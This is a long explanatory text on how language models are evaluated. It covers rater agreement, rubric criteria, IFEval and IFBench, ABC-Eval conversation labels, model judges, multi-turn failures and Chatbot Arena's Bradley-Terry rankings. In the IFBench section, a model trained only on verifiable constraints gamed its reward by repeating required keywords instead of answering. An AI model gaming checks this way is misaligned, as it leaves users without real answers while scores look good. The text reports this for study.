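The usual explanation is that averaging cancels random errors, but this is incomplete, because averaging also cancels real differences between answers. What matters is whether the groups of answers differ from one another. Suppose two evaluators rate answers that fall into groups, such as scenarios. Let G be the variance (the spread) of the groups' true averages, A the variance of true quality within a group, and E the variance of each evaluator's random error. If each average covers n answers, the correlation between the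 two evaluators' averages is

r = (G + A/n) / (G + A/n + E/n)

If G = 0.05, A = 0.55 and E = 0.40, the correlation is 0.60 for single answers (n = 1) and 0.93 for averages of 100 answers. The second is higher because averaging nearly removes A and E from the formula but leaves G unchanged. If the groups did not differ, G would be 0 and the correlation would be about 0.58 for any n.

Averaging does not remove an evaluator's persistent leanings, such as a fondness for one model's style. If each evaluator has independent leanings with variance B, then B is added to the denominator and n does not reduce it. However many answers one collects, the correlation approaches

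G / (G + B)

With B = 0.01, the correlation for 100 answers drops from 0.93 to 0.80, and it can never exceed 0.83.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived and estimated the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks with a single model judge. In this case, G stands for real differences between models, and B for a judge's biases towards particular models. Six current judges scored answers from 0 to 5 on prompts from four sources, and the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Adding judges can raise these ceilings because the judges' biases partly cancel, but adding prompts cannot.

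High correlations between average ratings, such as those between GPT-4 and the human raters, are easier to get when the models or scenarios differ a lot. They are weak evidence that an evaluator can distinguish two models of nearly equal quality.

### Naming a criterion does not define it

HELM Instruct has evaluators rate each answer on five named qualities, which should help if "better" is too vague. The evaluators disagreed most on conciseness and understandability, even though these sound like two of the simpler qualities.

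The correlation for understandability is low partly because the model judges gave most answers 5 out of 5, while people gave lower scores more often. When one evaluator's ratings hardly vary, they cannot correlate strongly with anyone else's, even if the typical difference is only a point.

The disagreement about conciseness is more genuine, and both model judges were stricter than people were. "Concise" might mean having few words or having no unnecessary words, and the seven tips for gym shoes would do better under the second definition. The researchers also gave the workers guidelines and graded examples, but withheld them from the model judges to save money. This difference in instructions may explain some of the gap between people and models.

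Later work supports the idea that instructions matter. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tested model judges on TopicalChat, a collection of conversations, and also found understandability to be the least reliable criterion. More detailed instructions tended to make the ratings more consistent when the prompt was reworded. Another remedy is to ask about something more concrete, such as the behaviours in ABC-Eval.

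Even when the five criteria are well defined, their ratings may not be independent. In a halo effect, a rater's general impression influences every rating. A teacher who likes an essay's argument, for example, may also be generous about its spelling. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of this in human ratings from as early as 1920, and follows the common advice to have judges consider one criterion at a time. HELM Instruct's prompt for model judges includes only one criterion, but each worker rated an answer on all five. The human ratings are therefore probably more prone to the effect, though Zhang and colleagues did not test for it.

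Others have found signs of a halo effect in model judges. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so five scores carried little more information than one. A halo effect could explain this, but a model that gives more correct answers may also give more complete ones. When the researchers asked about each criterion separately, the scores changed considerably but the order of the models stayed the same. If that holds generally, the halo effect matters less for ranking models than for diagnosing their weaknesses.

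Essay grading allows a stricter test, because trained people have scored the same texts. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how strongly a judge's scores for different aspects of an essay correlate after accounting for the essay's overall quality. Scoring each aspect in a separate request roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. In a direct comparison on two sets of English essays, no model judge showed more halo than the worse of two trained human raters. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because an earlier one with different essays suggested the opposite.

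An overall verdict also depends on how the judge weighs the separate qualities. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked model judges to rate answers on the same five criteria and give an overall preference, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. Across the models compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and only 0.11 with conciseness. When they altered one model's answers, changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Few people who want accurate information would choose those weights, which is a good argument for reporting the criteria separately.

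### How absolute are absolute ratings?

The hardest requirement of the three to meet is that a score should mean something on its own. HELM Instruct's written options help, but a 4 from a strict evaluator still means something different from a 4 from a lenient one, and a correlation doesn't show that difference.

In Sunkavalli's study, twelve model judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below them. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. A benchmark that made this change would appear to show a sudden decline in quality.

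With training, people can score more consistently. On English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. One can also correct a model judge by comparing its scores with human scores on a small sample. A sample of 100 essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. The correction removes a judge's general strictness but not its disagreements about particular essays.

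Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because a strict judge is strict with both answers. In a smaller experiment with 11 models, Anand asked four judges which of two answers was better and obtained a ceiling of 0.986, well above any ceiling for ratings. The main drawback was position bias, since a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias.

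Comparisons therefore rank models more reliably, but measuring how good the models are still requires ratings from evaluators who apply a known, consistent standard. An evaluation can collect both. For each task, Scale Labs had three annotators rate two answers separately and then state a preference between them on a seven-point scale.

### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether a model followed some instructions, such as a minimum word count, without a rater. The IFEval benchmark uses instructions of this kind. Its score is absolute in a stronger sense than a rating, because the program applies the same rule to every model.

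Even these rules leave room for interpretation. If a user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting symbols make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the answer without bold or italic marks, without the first line or without the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An opening such as "Sure, here it is" then doesn't cause a failure, but an answer that exceeds a word limit can also pass. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one.

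Scores then rose quickly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 95.9%. To test how reliable this ability was, they wrote ten similar versions of each prompt, for example by rephrasing it or changing the required number of words. A model got credit only if it passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%, and the weakest model's fell by 61.8%.

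Some drop is inevitable under such a strict rule. A model that passed each version independently with a probability of 0.959 would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests its failures were concentrated in certain prompts. The stricter score still adds information because it changed the order of the models, with Google's Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th place to 7th.

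Another explanation for high IFEval scores is that developers train on its 25 types of constraint. To test this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). It has 58 new types of constraint and 300 prompts based on real user requests. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop in scores, but the new constraints are also harder. For example, one requires an answer to contain two statements for every question.

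IFBench did not stay difficult for long. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard for current models, Grok 4.3 is first with 83.3%, followed by two models with 82.9%. With 300 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 2 percentage points, so the gap is too small to rank the top three reliably.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Tülu, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to optimize for constraints alone, rewarding it whenever a program confirmed that it had met them. In another version, the reward also depended on a reward model's score for the whole answer. AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers with those of another model, serves here as a rough measure of general quality.

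| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and overall quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone improved both constraint scores but cut the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. In an extreme case, a prompt asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit and required the answer to have at least 972 words and include several unrelated keywords. The model's answer consisted of the keywords repeated over and over.

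The method also leaves out most of what people ask for. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that a program can verify because nobody can write a clear rule for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone". Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real requests cannot be checked this way, and that their own can seem contrived. Other benchmarks also split up each instruction but have a model check the parts. According to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), InfoBench turns each instruction into yes-or-no questions about content, style and format, much like the criteria in HealthBench. This covers far more of what users want, but the score again depends on a judge's interpretation.

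## ABC-Eval: counting behaviours in conversation

HELM Instruct's evaluators often disagreed because a word like "conciseness" can mean different things. ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation, replaces ratings of such qualities with narrower questions. It also covers whole conversations, which HELM and HELM Instruct left out. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had annotators read a conversation and mark whether each of the chatbot's messages showed particular behaviours, such as self-contradiction or a false statement of fact. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its messages that show it.

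### Sixteen yes-or-no labels

The researchers took most of their candidate behaviours from earlier studies of chatbot errors. They split the 16 labels into eight tasks, so that an annotator never had to keep more than four in mind.

| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Uninterpretable (all or part of the message is hard to understand) |
| Manners | Antisocial (insulting, hateful or very vulgar) |
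| The chatbot itself | Preference information (its likes, wishes or values); life information (its supposed life or experiences) |
| Emotion | Empathetic; lack of empathy |
| Common sense | Commonsense contradiction |
| Knowledge | Fact usage (correct expert or encyclopedic knowledge); fact contradiction (false or invented knowledge) |
| Consistency | Self-contradiction; partner contradiction (contradicts or misremembers what the user said); redundant |
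| Relevance | Ignore (ignores the user's last message); irrelevant; follow-up; topic switch |

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her dog died last week, and the chatbot replies that it is very sorry and has never had a pet. An annotator would mark this message as empathetic and as life information. The user says the dog was fourteen, and the chatbot answers that this is a good age, but that the oldest dog on record lived to 45. This message is a follow-up and a fact contradiction. The user says the house feels empty in the evenings, and the chatbot suggests taking the dog for a walk, which is a partner contradiction and shows a lack of empathy. When she repeats that the dog is dead, the chatbot says that its own cat always cheers it up. This message shows a lack of empathy again, and is also life information and a self-contradiction.

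The chatbot sent four messages, so its rate is 50% for lack of empathy and 25% for each of the three kinds of contradiction. A developer can see from these rates what to fix, but could not from a rating of 2 out of 5. The labels still require judgment. One annotator might say that suggesting a walk ignores the user's message, while another might see it as a clumsy response to her loneliness.

To reduce such differences, annotators first practised on three conversations and saw an explanation for each mistake. They could work on a task only if they made at most one or two mistakes, depending on the task, in the third conversation.

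### Four methods on the same conversations

Finch and colleagues picked their chatbots in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so their results describe an older generation of systems. After a pilot, they dropped two of the six candidates because they could not hold a conversation. One of the two, designed for empathetic replies, did well on single messages but answered "I am sure you will do great!" when a user asked what it did for work.

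The remaining four chatbots were BlenderBot 2, Emora, BART-FiD-RAG (which looks up information before replying), and an earlier Blender model with a filter against contradictions. Forty-six students held 400 conversations with them, 100 per chatbot. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Paid annotators then evaluated the conversations in four ways. They applied the ABC-Eval labels, rated each chatbot message from 1 to 5, rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two conversations. The ratings and choices all used the same eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality.

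A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Agreement was higher for most behaviour labels than for most ratings or pairwise choices. Rare behaviours, such as insults, had too few cases for a precise measure of agreement.

The researchers also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure distinguished at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair. The last column below gives the average count across each method's measures.

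| Method | Median time | Estimated cost for 400 conversations | Pairs of chatbots told apart, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating whole conversations | 2.8 minutes | $374 | 2.3 |
| Pairwise choice | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 | 0.8 |
| Rating every message | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 | 3.3 |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 | 3.3 |

On average, the behaviour labels were no more sensitive than ratings of every message, but they did better on some subjects. The fact contradiction label distinguished all six pairs, while message ratings of informativeness distinguished four. The self-contradiction label distinguished five pairs, while message ratings of consistency distinguished two. After the study, Finch and colleagues dropped the less useful labels, which cut the time for ABC-Eval to 15.2 minutes per conversation, less than rating every message took.

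Pairwise choice looks very weak here, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Each comparison gives only one verdict per quality, while 32 conversations contain roughly 480 chatbot messages to label. Annotators could also make about seven comparisons in the time it takes to apply the shortened list of labels to two conversations, or about two if people first had to hold new conversations to compare. The study shows that a small number of comparisons reveals little about specific qualities, but it leaves open whether a large number of votes can rank chatbots well. Finch and colleagues think rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality.

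The chatbots of 2021 violated common sense in about 15% to 20% of their messages. Self-contradictions, partner contradictions and redundant messages each appeared in about 5%. If errors were independent, a chatbot that made one type of error in 5% of its messages would make it at least once in 54% of conversations in which it sent 15 messages (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

### Which behaviours matter

A list of error rates doesn't show which errors bother people most. Researchers can estimate this with regression, which models overall satisfaction as a weighted sum of separate measures. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the rates of different behaviours in a conversation,

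satisfaction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

A program finds the weights b that minimize the squared errors. R² is the share of the variation in satisfaction that the measures account for.

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed this approach in 1997 for spoken systems that carried out tasks such as looking up trains. They modelled performance as success at the task minus the costs of the conversation:

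Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the system and the user exchanged the right information, corrected for chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances. The function N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that the weights α and wᵢ are comparable. The weights come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings.

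Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data from 16 users of two timetable systems. System A succeeded more often, with an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66 for system B, but its conversations contained 27 utterances repairing misunderstandings, against 10 for B. In a regression predicting user satisfaction, success had a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variance. B therefore scored higher overall, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

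The total number of utterances dropped out of the regression equation. Length and repairs had a correlation of 0.91, so the regression could not separate their effects, and the result does not show that users liked long conversations.

Walker and colleagues also warned against applying the weights to other systems without testing them. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes such a test with three real systems, for email, voice dialling and train schedules. Weights learned on one system predicted satisfaction with another much better in some cases than in others.

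In the ABC-Eval study, the students who held the conversations gave the satisfaction scores and other people supplied the labels, so one person's general impression could not influence both. Empathy, relevance, consistency and common sense predicted quality well, but displays of factual knowledge did not. ABC-Eval as a whole also explained more of the variation in quality than the other methods did. However, it had about twice as many measures, which gave it an advantage because adding a measure can never lower R².

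Such a regression shows which of the listed behaviours go along with satisfaction in the conversations studied, but it does not prove that the behaviours cause it. It also gives little information about rare behaviours. For example, the four chatbots almost never insulted anyone, so the data could not show how much an insult matters, even though one could easily ruin a conversation.

Regression also cannot show that the list is complete. If annotators have no label for a behaviour, its effect ends up in the error term or in the weight of a related behaviour. A better check is to apply the list to new conversations and count the problems it misses. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, did this with six kinds of failure they had identified in conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. Of 1,354 other conversations with a substantive problem, only 47.5% matched one of the six. Most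 of the rest involved problems that the list was not meant to cover, such as invented facts and failed tools, but a developer who relied on the list alone would still have missed them.

### Can a model apply the labels?

In the original study, having people annotate one conversation for one label cost between $0.29 and $1.96. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) used ChatGPT-3.5 to apply nine of the labels to messages from the same chatbots, at about $0.02 per label per conversation.

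The results were poor, but accuracy alone would have hidden this. The model agreed with the annotators about self-contradiction on 83% of messages. But annotators found self-contradictions in only about 6% of messages, so a judge that never marked any would have agreed with them on about 94%. The researchers therefore also reported the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's marks that were correct with the share of real cases it found. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.21 for self-contradiction. Two human annotators scored only 0.44 when compared with each other, so even this apparently objective label was hard to apply.

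Newer judges are better, but they still detect some problems poorly. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) used eight labels based on ABC-Eval to mark problems in 600 conversations in six languages. The judges, which included GPT-5 and o3, were about as good as people at recognizing conversations without a given problem. But even the best judges had F1 scores below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense. Small and medium-sized open models wrote the chatbots' messages and other models played the users, so the study is a better test of the judges than of current chatbots.

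Rare behaviours remain difficult to label. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared OpenAI's o4-mini with five human annotators on ten behaviours in 1,080 messages. Overall, the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. But for logical contradictions, which the annotators found in only about six messages, the correlation was 0.21 among annotators and 0.04 between the annotators and the model. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few cases.

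Judges sometimes disagree because a label is poorly defined. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with them. For the label that recorded what became of the disputed claim, Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between a model judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. A better model judge could hardly raise agreement much until the researchers define the categories more clearly.

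The strongest recent result comes from *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), in which Claude Opus 5 answered multiple-choice questions about spoken conversations. It agreed with the majority of five experts in 89.3% of cases, while the experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88%. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because a majority verdict varies less than one person's and is therefore easier to match. Still, current models can evidently apply some labels about as consistently as experts do.

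### Failures that appear over many turns

Some behaviours, such as contradicting one of its own earlier messages, cannot occur in a chatbot's first reply. Others may take time to appear. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as claiming to have feelings. For most of them, more than half of first appearances came in the second to fifth exchange.

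This alone doesn't show that the behaviours become more common. If a behaviour had a 20% chance of occurring in each of five replies, about 70% of its first appearances would still come after the first reply. But the researchers found that one behaviour made others more likely in later replies. Either way, a test that stops after one reply would miss much of what users see.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how conversation affects performance by giving 15 models the same tasks all at once and in pieces, using six kinds of task. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model given all the facts at once can work out that he needs five hours. If the melting comes up only at the end, the model may already have answered "three hours" and stick to it.

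Average performance fell from 90% to 65% when simulated users revealed the task step by step. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Models often guessed missing details, answered too early and then relied on their own wrong answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. That may affect how developers should fix the problem, but users get worse answers whatever the cause.

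Newer models have the same problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that all five models they tested did worse when they received the task in pieces. The loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and up to 22.4 for the others. They then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Average performance over all tasks rose by only 2.7 points. A model's earlier replies can therefore mislead it, but they often help, and they explain only a small part of the average loss.

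Hy-MultiTurn tests longer conversations, with 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. In one, a user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of messages later, asks for flowers for the home. A good answer leaves out lilies and other flowers toxic to cats. GPT-5.5 did best overall, earning 77.2% of the available points, but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its answers. These numbers don't describe ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues selected the tasks partly for their difficulty.

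Separate scores for the six kinds of failure are more informative than the total. Grok 4.5 had the highest score of any model, 78.0%, for linking a word like "it" to something mentioned many messages earlier, but scored only 48.9% on remembering and applying early details such as the cat. No model scored above 64.8% on waiting to act until the user's stated conditions were met. The scores still don't show why a model failed. In a task about pet safety, Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and knew that lilies are toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats.

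## Chatbot Arena: how votes become a ranking

An annotator took about 15 minutes to apply even the shortened list of ABC-Eval labels to one conversation. A visitor to Chatbot Arena casts one unpaid vote and doesn't have to explain it, so the site can collect far more judgments. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in spring 2023, and the site later became a company. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models.

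### One vote, from prompt to data

When a visitor enters a prompt, such as a request for a packing list for a week in Iceland, the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can choose either answer, call a tie or click "both are bad", and can keep chatting with both models before deciding. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear right after the vote, and the site then picks new models. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

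Some visitors try to get around the anonymity by asking the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a classifier that finds these conversations so that the Arena can discard their votes, which make up less than 4% of the total. Another filter limits how often the most common prompts count and removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, the Arena has also dropped the votes of users whose choices look arbitrary.

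The basic ranking uses very little of each vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes each entry in the data as two model names and a win, a loss or a tie. "Both are bad" has no category of its own, so two useless packing lists produce the same record as two excellent ones.

### Who votes, and why developers paid attention

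The founders described their voters and methods in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). About 90,000 people had voted by then. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%, and no other language reached 2%. A program sorted the prompts into 600 topic clusters, from poetry to database queries, and the largest contained only 1% of the prompts. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so the votes mostly concern first replies and rarely capture failures that appear later.

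Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. They also warned that prompts typed into a public chat page may differ from those in professional use. Still, voters wrote their own prompts, whereas most benchmarks consisted of fixed questions with stored answers.

Fixed questions also tend to end up in models' training data, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* gives this as the main reason for building the site. The Arena gets new prompts every day and needs no answer key. LMArena later estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh. Even *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticizes the platform's private testing of unreleased models, grants that live evaluation can in principle keep up with what models can do.

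### From Elo to a joint fit

At first the Arena ranked models with Elo, the rating system used in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

After the vote, A's rating changes by

K × (y − E)

where y is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K determines how much a single vote matters.

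With this method, the order of the votes affects the result. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B's win is then a mild upset, so B gains slightly more than 16 points and finishes about 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would finish ahead.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A language model normally stays the same until its developer replaces it, and the Arena has the full record of votes. LMSYS therefore announced in *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 blog post, that it would fit all the votes at once. It had previously averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which gave stable scores but confidence intervals that were too wide. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains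 that a joint fit settles on a final value, which sequential ratings never do, but loses their ability to adapt when the data change.

The joint fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength and predicts results with the same formula as Elo. The fitted scores are those under which the recorded votes are most probable. If pₙ is the predicted result for the first model in vote n, the program maximizes the log-likelihood

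log L = Σ [yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ)]

A tie has y = ½, so it counts as half a win and half a loss. Huang and colleagues describe a version that counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. This doubles every term, so the scores are the same.

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the scale can start anywhere. If θ is a model's fitted strength in base-10 units, then

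Arena score = 400 × θ + 1000 + shift

In the version that Huang and colleagues studied, the shift sets the score of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to exactly 1,114. Chiang and colleagues use e instead of 10 as the base in the ranking formula, and one unit of strength in their paper equals about 174 points.

The expected result for the higher-scoring of two models is therefore

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

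A gap of 10 rating points gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 51.4%, and a gap of 70 points gives about 60%. A tie counts as half a win, so 60% could mean 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses in 100 votes. On the November 2026 leaderboard, first place was 7 points ahead of second, which corresponds to 51%, and 34 points ahead of fifteenth, which corresponds to 55%.

Counting each tie as half a win pulls the scores together. Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes ties. Excluding them removed 964 of the leading model's 4,273 votes and increased its lead over sixth place from 23 points to 28. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues that an Elo-type system does not model ties. Half-credit produces an expected score, but it can't predict how often two models will tie.

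### Three models by hand

Suppose each pair of three models receives 100 votes. A gets 60 points against B, B gets 60 against C, and A gets 60 against C. Because the results are symmetrical, B must lie halfway between A and C. Let d be the gap between neighbours, and let p(d) be the expected result for a lead of d. Leaving out the constant for B's score, the log-likelihood is

2 × [60 log p(d) + 40 log(1 − p(d))] + 60 log p(2d) + 40 log(1 − p(2d))

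At the maximum, each model's predicted total equals its actual total. A has 120 points, so

100 p(d) + 100 p(2d) = 120

Trying a few values gives d ≈ 47. If B is at 1000, then A is at 1047 and C at 953. These ratings predict that A wins 56.7% of votes against B and 63.3% against C, although A actually won 60% in both pairings. The fitted ratings are a compromise because a single strength per model cannot reproduce all three results.

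### What the ranking assumes

With one strength per model, the predicted result for any two models has to be the same for every prompt and every voter. In Chiang and colleagues' own data, however, results varied widely by topic. They compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations, which would be gaps of about 590 and 23 Arena points. The overall score averages over whatever people happen to ask, so it can change when they start asking for other things.

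A model's strength also has to stay constant over time. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the gap: people preferred the older version, the voters had changed, or the comparison was unfair because the older version had never met the models added after its retirement. To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back, and it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

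Strengths on a single scale must also be transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. All three would get the same score, so the ranking would predict an even result for every pair. The win rates in Chiang and colleagues' paper contain such a cycle: Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which beat Claude 2.1, which beat Gemini Pro. This cycle could be due to chance, because Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro had been compared only 74 times. The researchers also describe a variant of the statistical model that allows cycles.

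The comparisons must connect all the models. Two models that have never been compared directly can still be ranked through shared opponents, but if no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the votes can't determine the gap between the two groups' scores. A model that won every vote would have no finite score, because a higher score would always fit the votes better.

Finally, the choice of opponents must not distort the scores. An uneven mix of opponents would only make some scores less precise if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, but it changes the scores when the model is only approximately right. In the three-model example, if A and C meet 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 60%, the fit has to match that pair more closely. A's lead over B then drops from 47 points to 37, although no win rate has changed. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards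 can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had even numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, was the most consistent when the numbers were uneven.

The Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. In the example, each vote between A and C would count one tenth as much, and A's lead would return to 47 points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* concludes that the scores remain unbiased however the site chooses pairs. This is too strong in general, because the weights cannot correct for who visits the site or what they ask.

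The Arena corrects for some other biases separately. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of single-model chats into battles between two random models, and since May it has counted those votes in the ranking. The votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The Arena added a term for each bias to the formula to estimate its size during fitting and remove it from the scores. Its adjustment for the style of answers works similarly.

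### Which models meet

Random pairing wastes votes on pairs whose result is already well known. Chiang and colleagues therefore made the probability of showing a pair proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. For a pair with n votes and variance V, this is

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes would appear about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. When the researchers simulated votes from the fitted scores, random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate the win rates of individual pairs equally well (6,800 instead of 4,400). It needed only 5% more for the overall scores, because they already combine information from many pairs.

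The current policy is simpler and usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, although Arena may show new and leading models more often (Arena, 2026). At least one model in every battle must be public. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard.

### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

Until July 2025, the Arena calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fitting the scores again. After many rounds, the spread of each model's scores shows how uncertain its score is. The Arena now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing. Chiang and colleagues had already tested a formula of this type, known as the sandwich estimator. With enough votes, its intervals are valid even if the Bradley-Terry model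 is only an approximation, because the estimator measures how far the votes deviate from the model's predictions.

Until November 2025, models with overlapping intervals could share a rank. Since then, Arena has given each model its own rank, based on the score alone, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit.

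On a leaderboard from November 2026, for example, Arena gave the leading model a score of 1526 ± 10, an interval of 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above it, so the leader's best possible rank was 1. The next two models scored 1522 ± 5 and 1511 ± 6. Their upper limits of 1527 and 1517 were above 1516, while the fourth model's upper limit was 1513, so the leader's worst possible rank was 3. Its rank spread was therefore 1 to 3. Models whose spreads overlap count as tied, even though the list puts one above the other.

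### How the founders tested the votes

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them and checked facts with a search engine. They spent three to five minutes on each battle.

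| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
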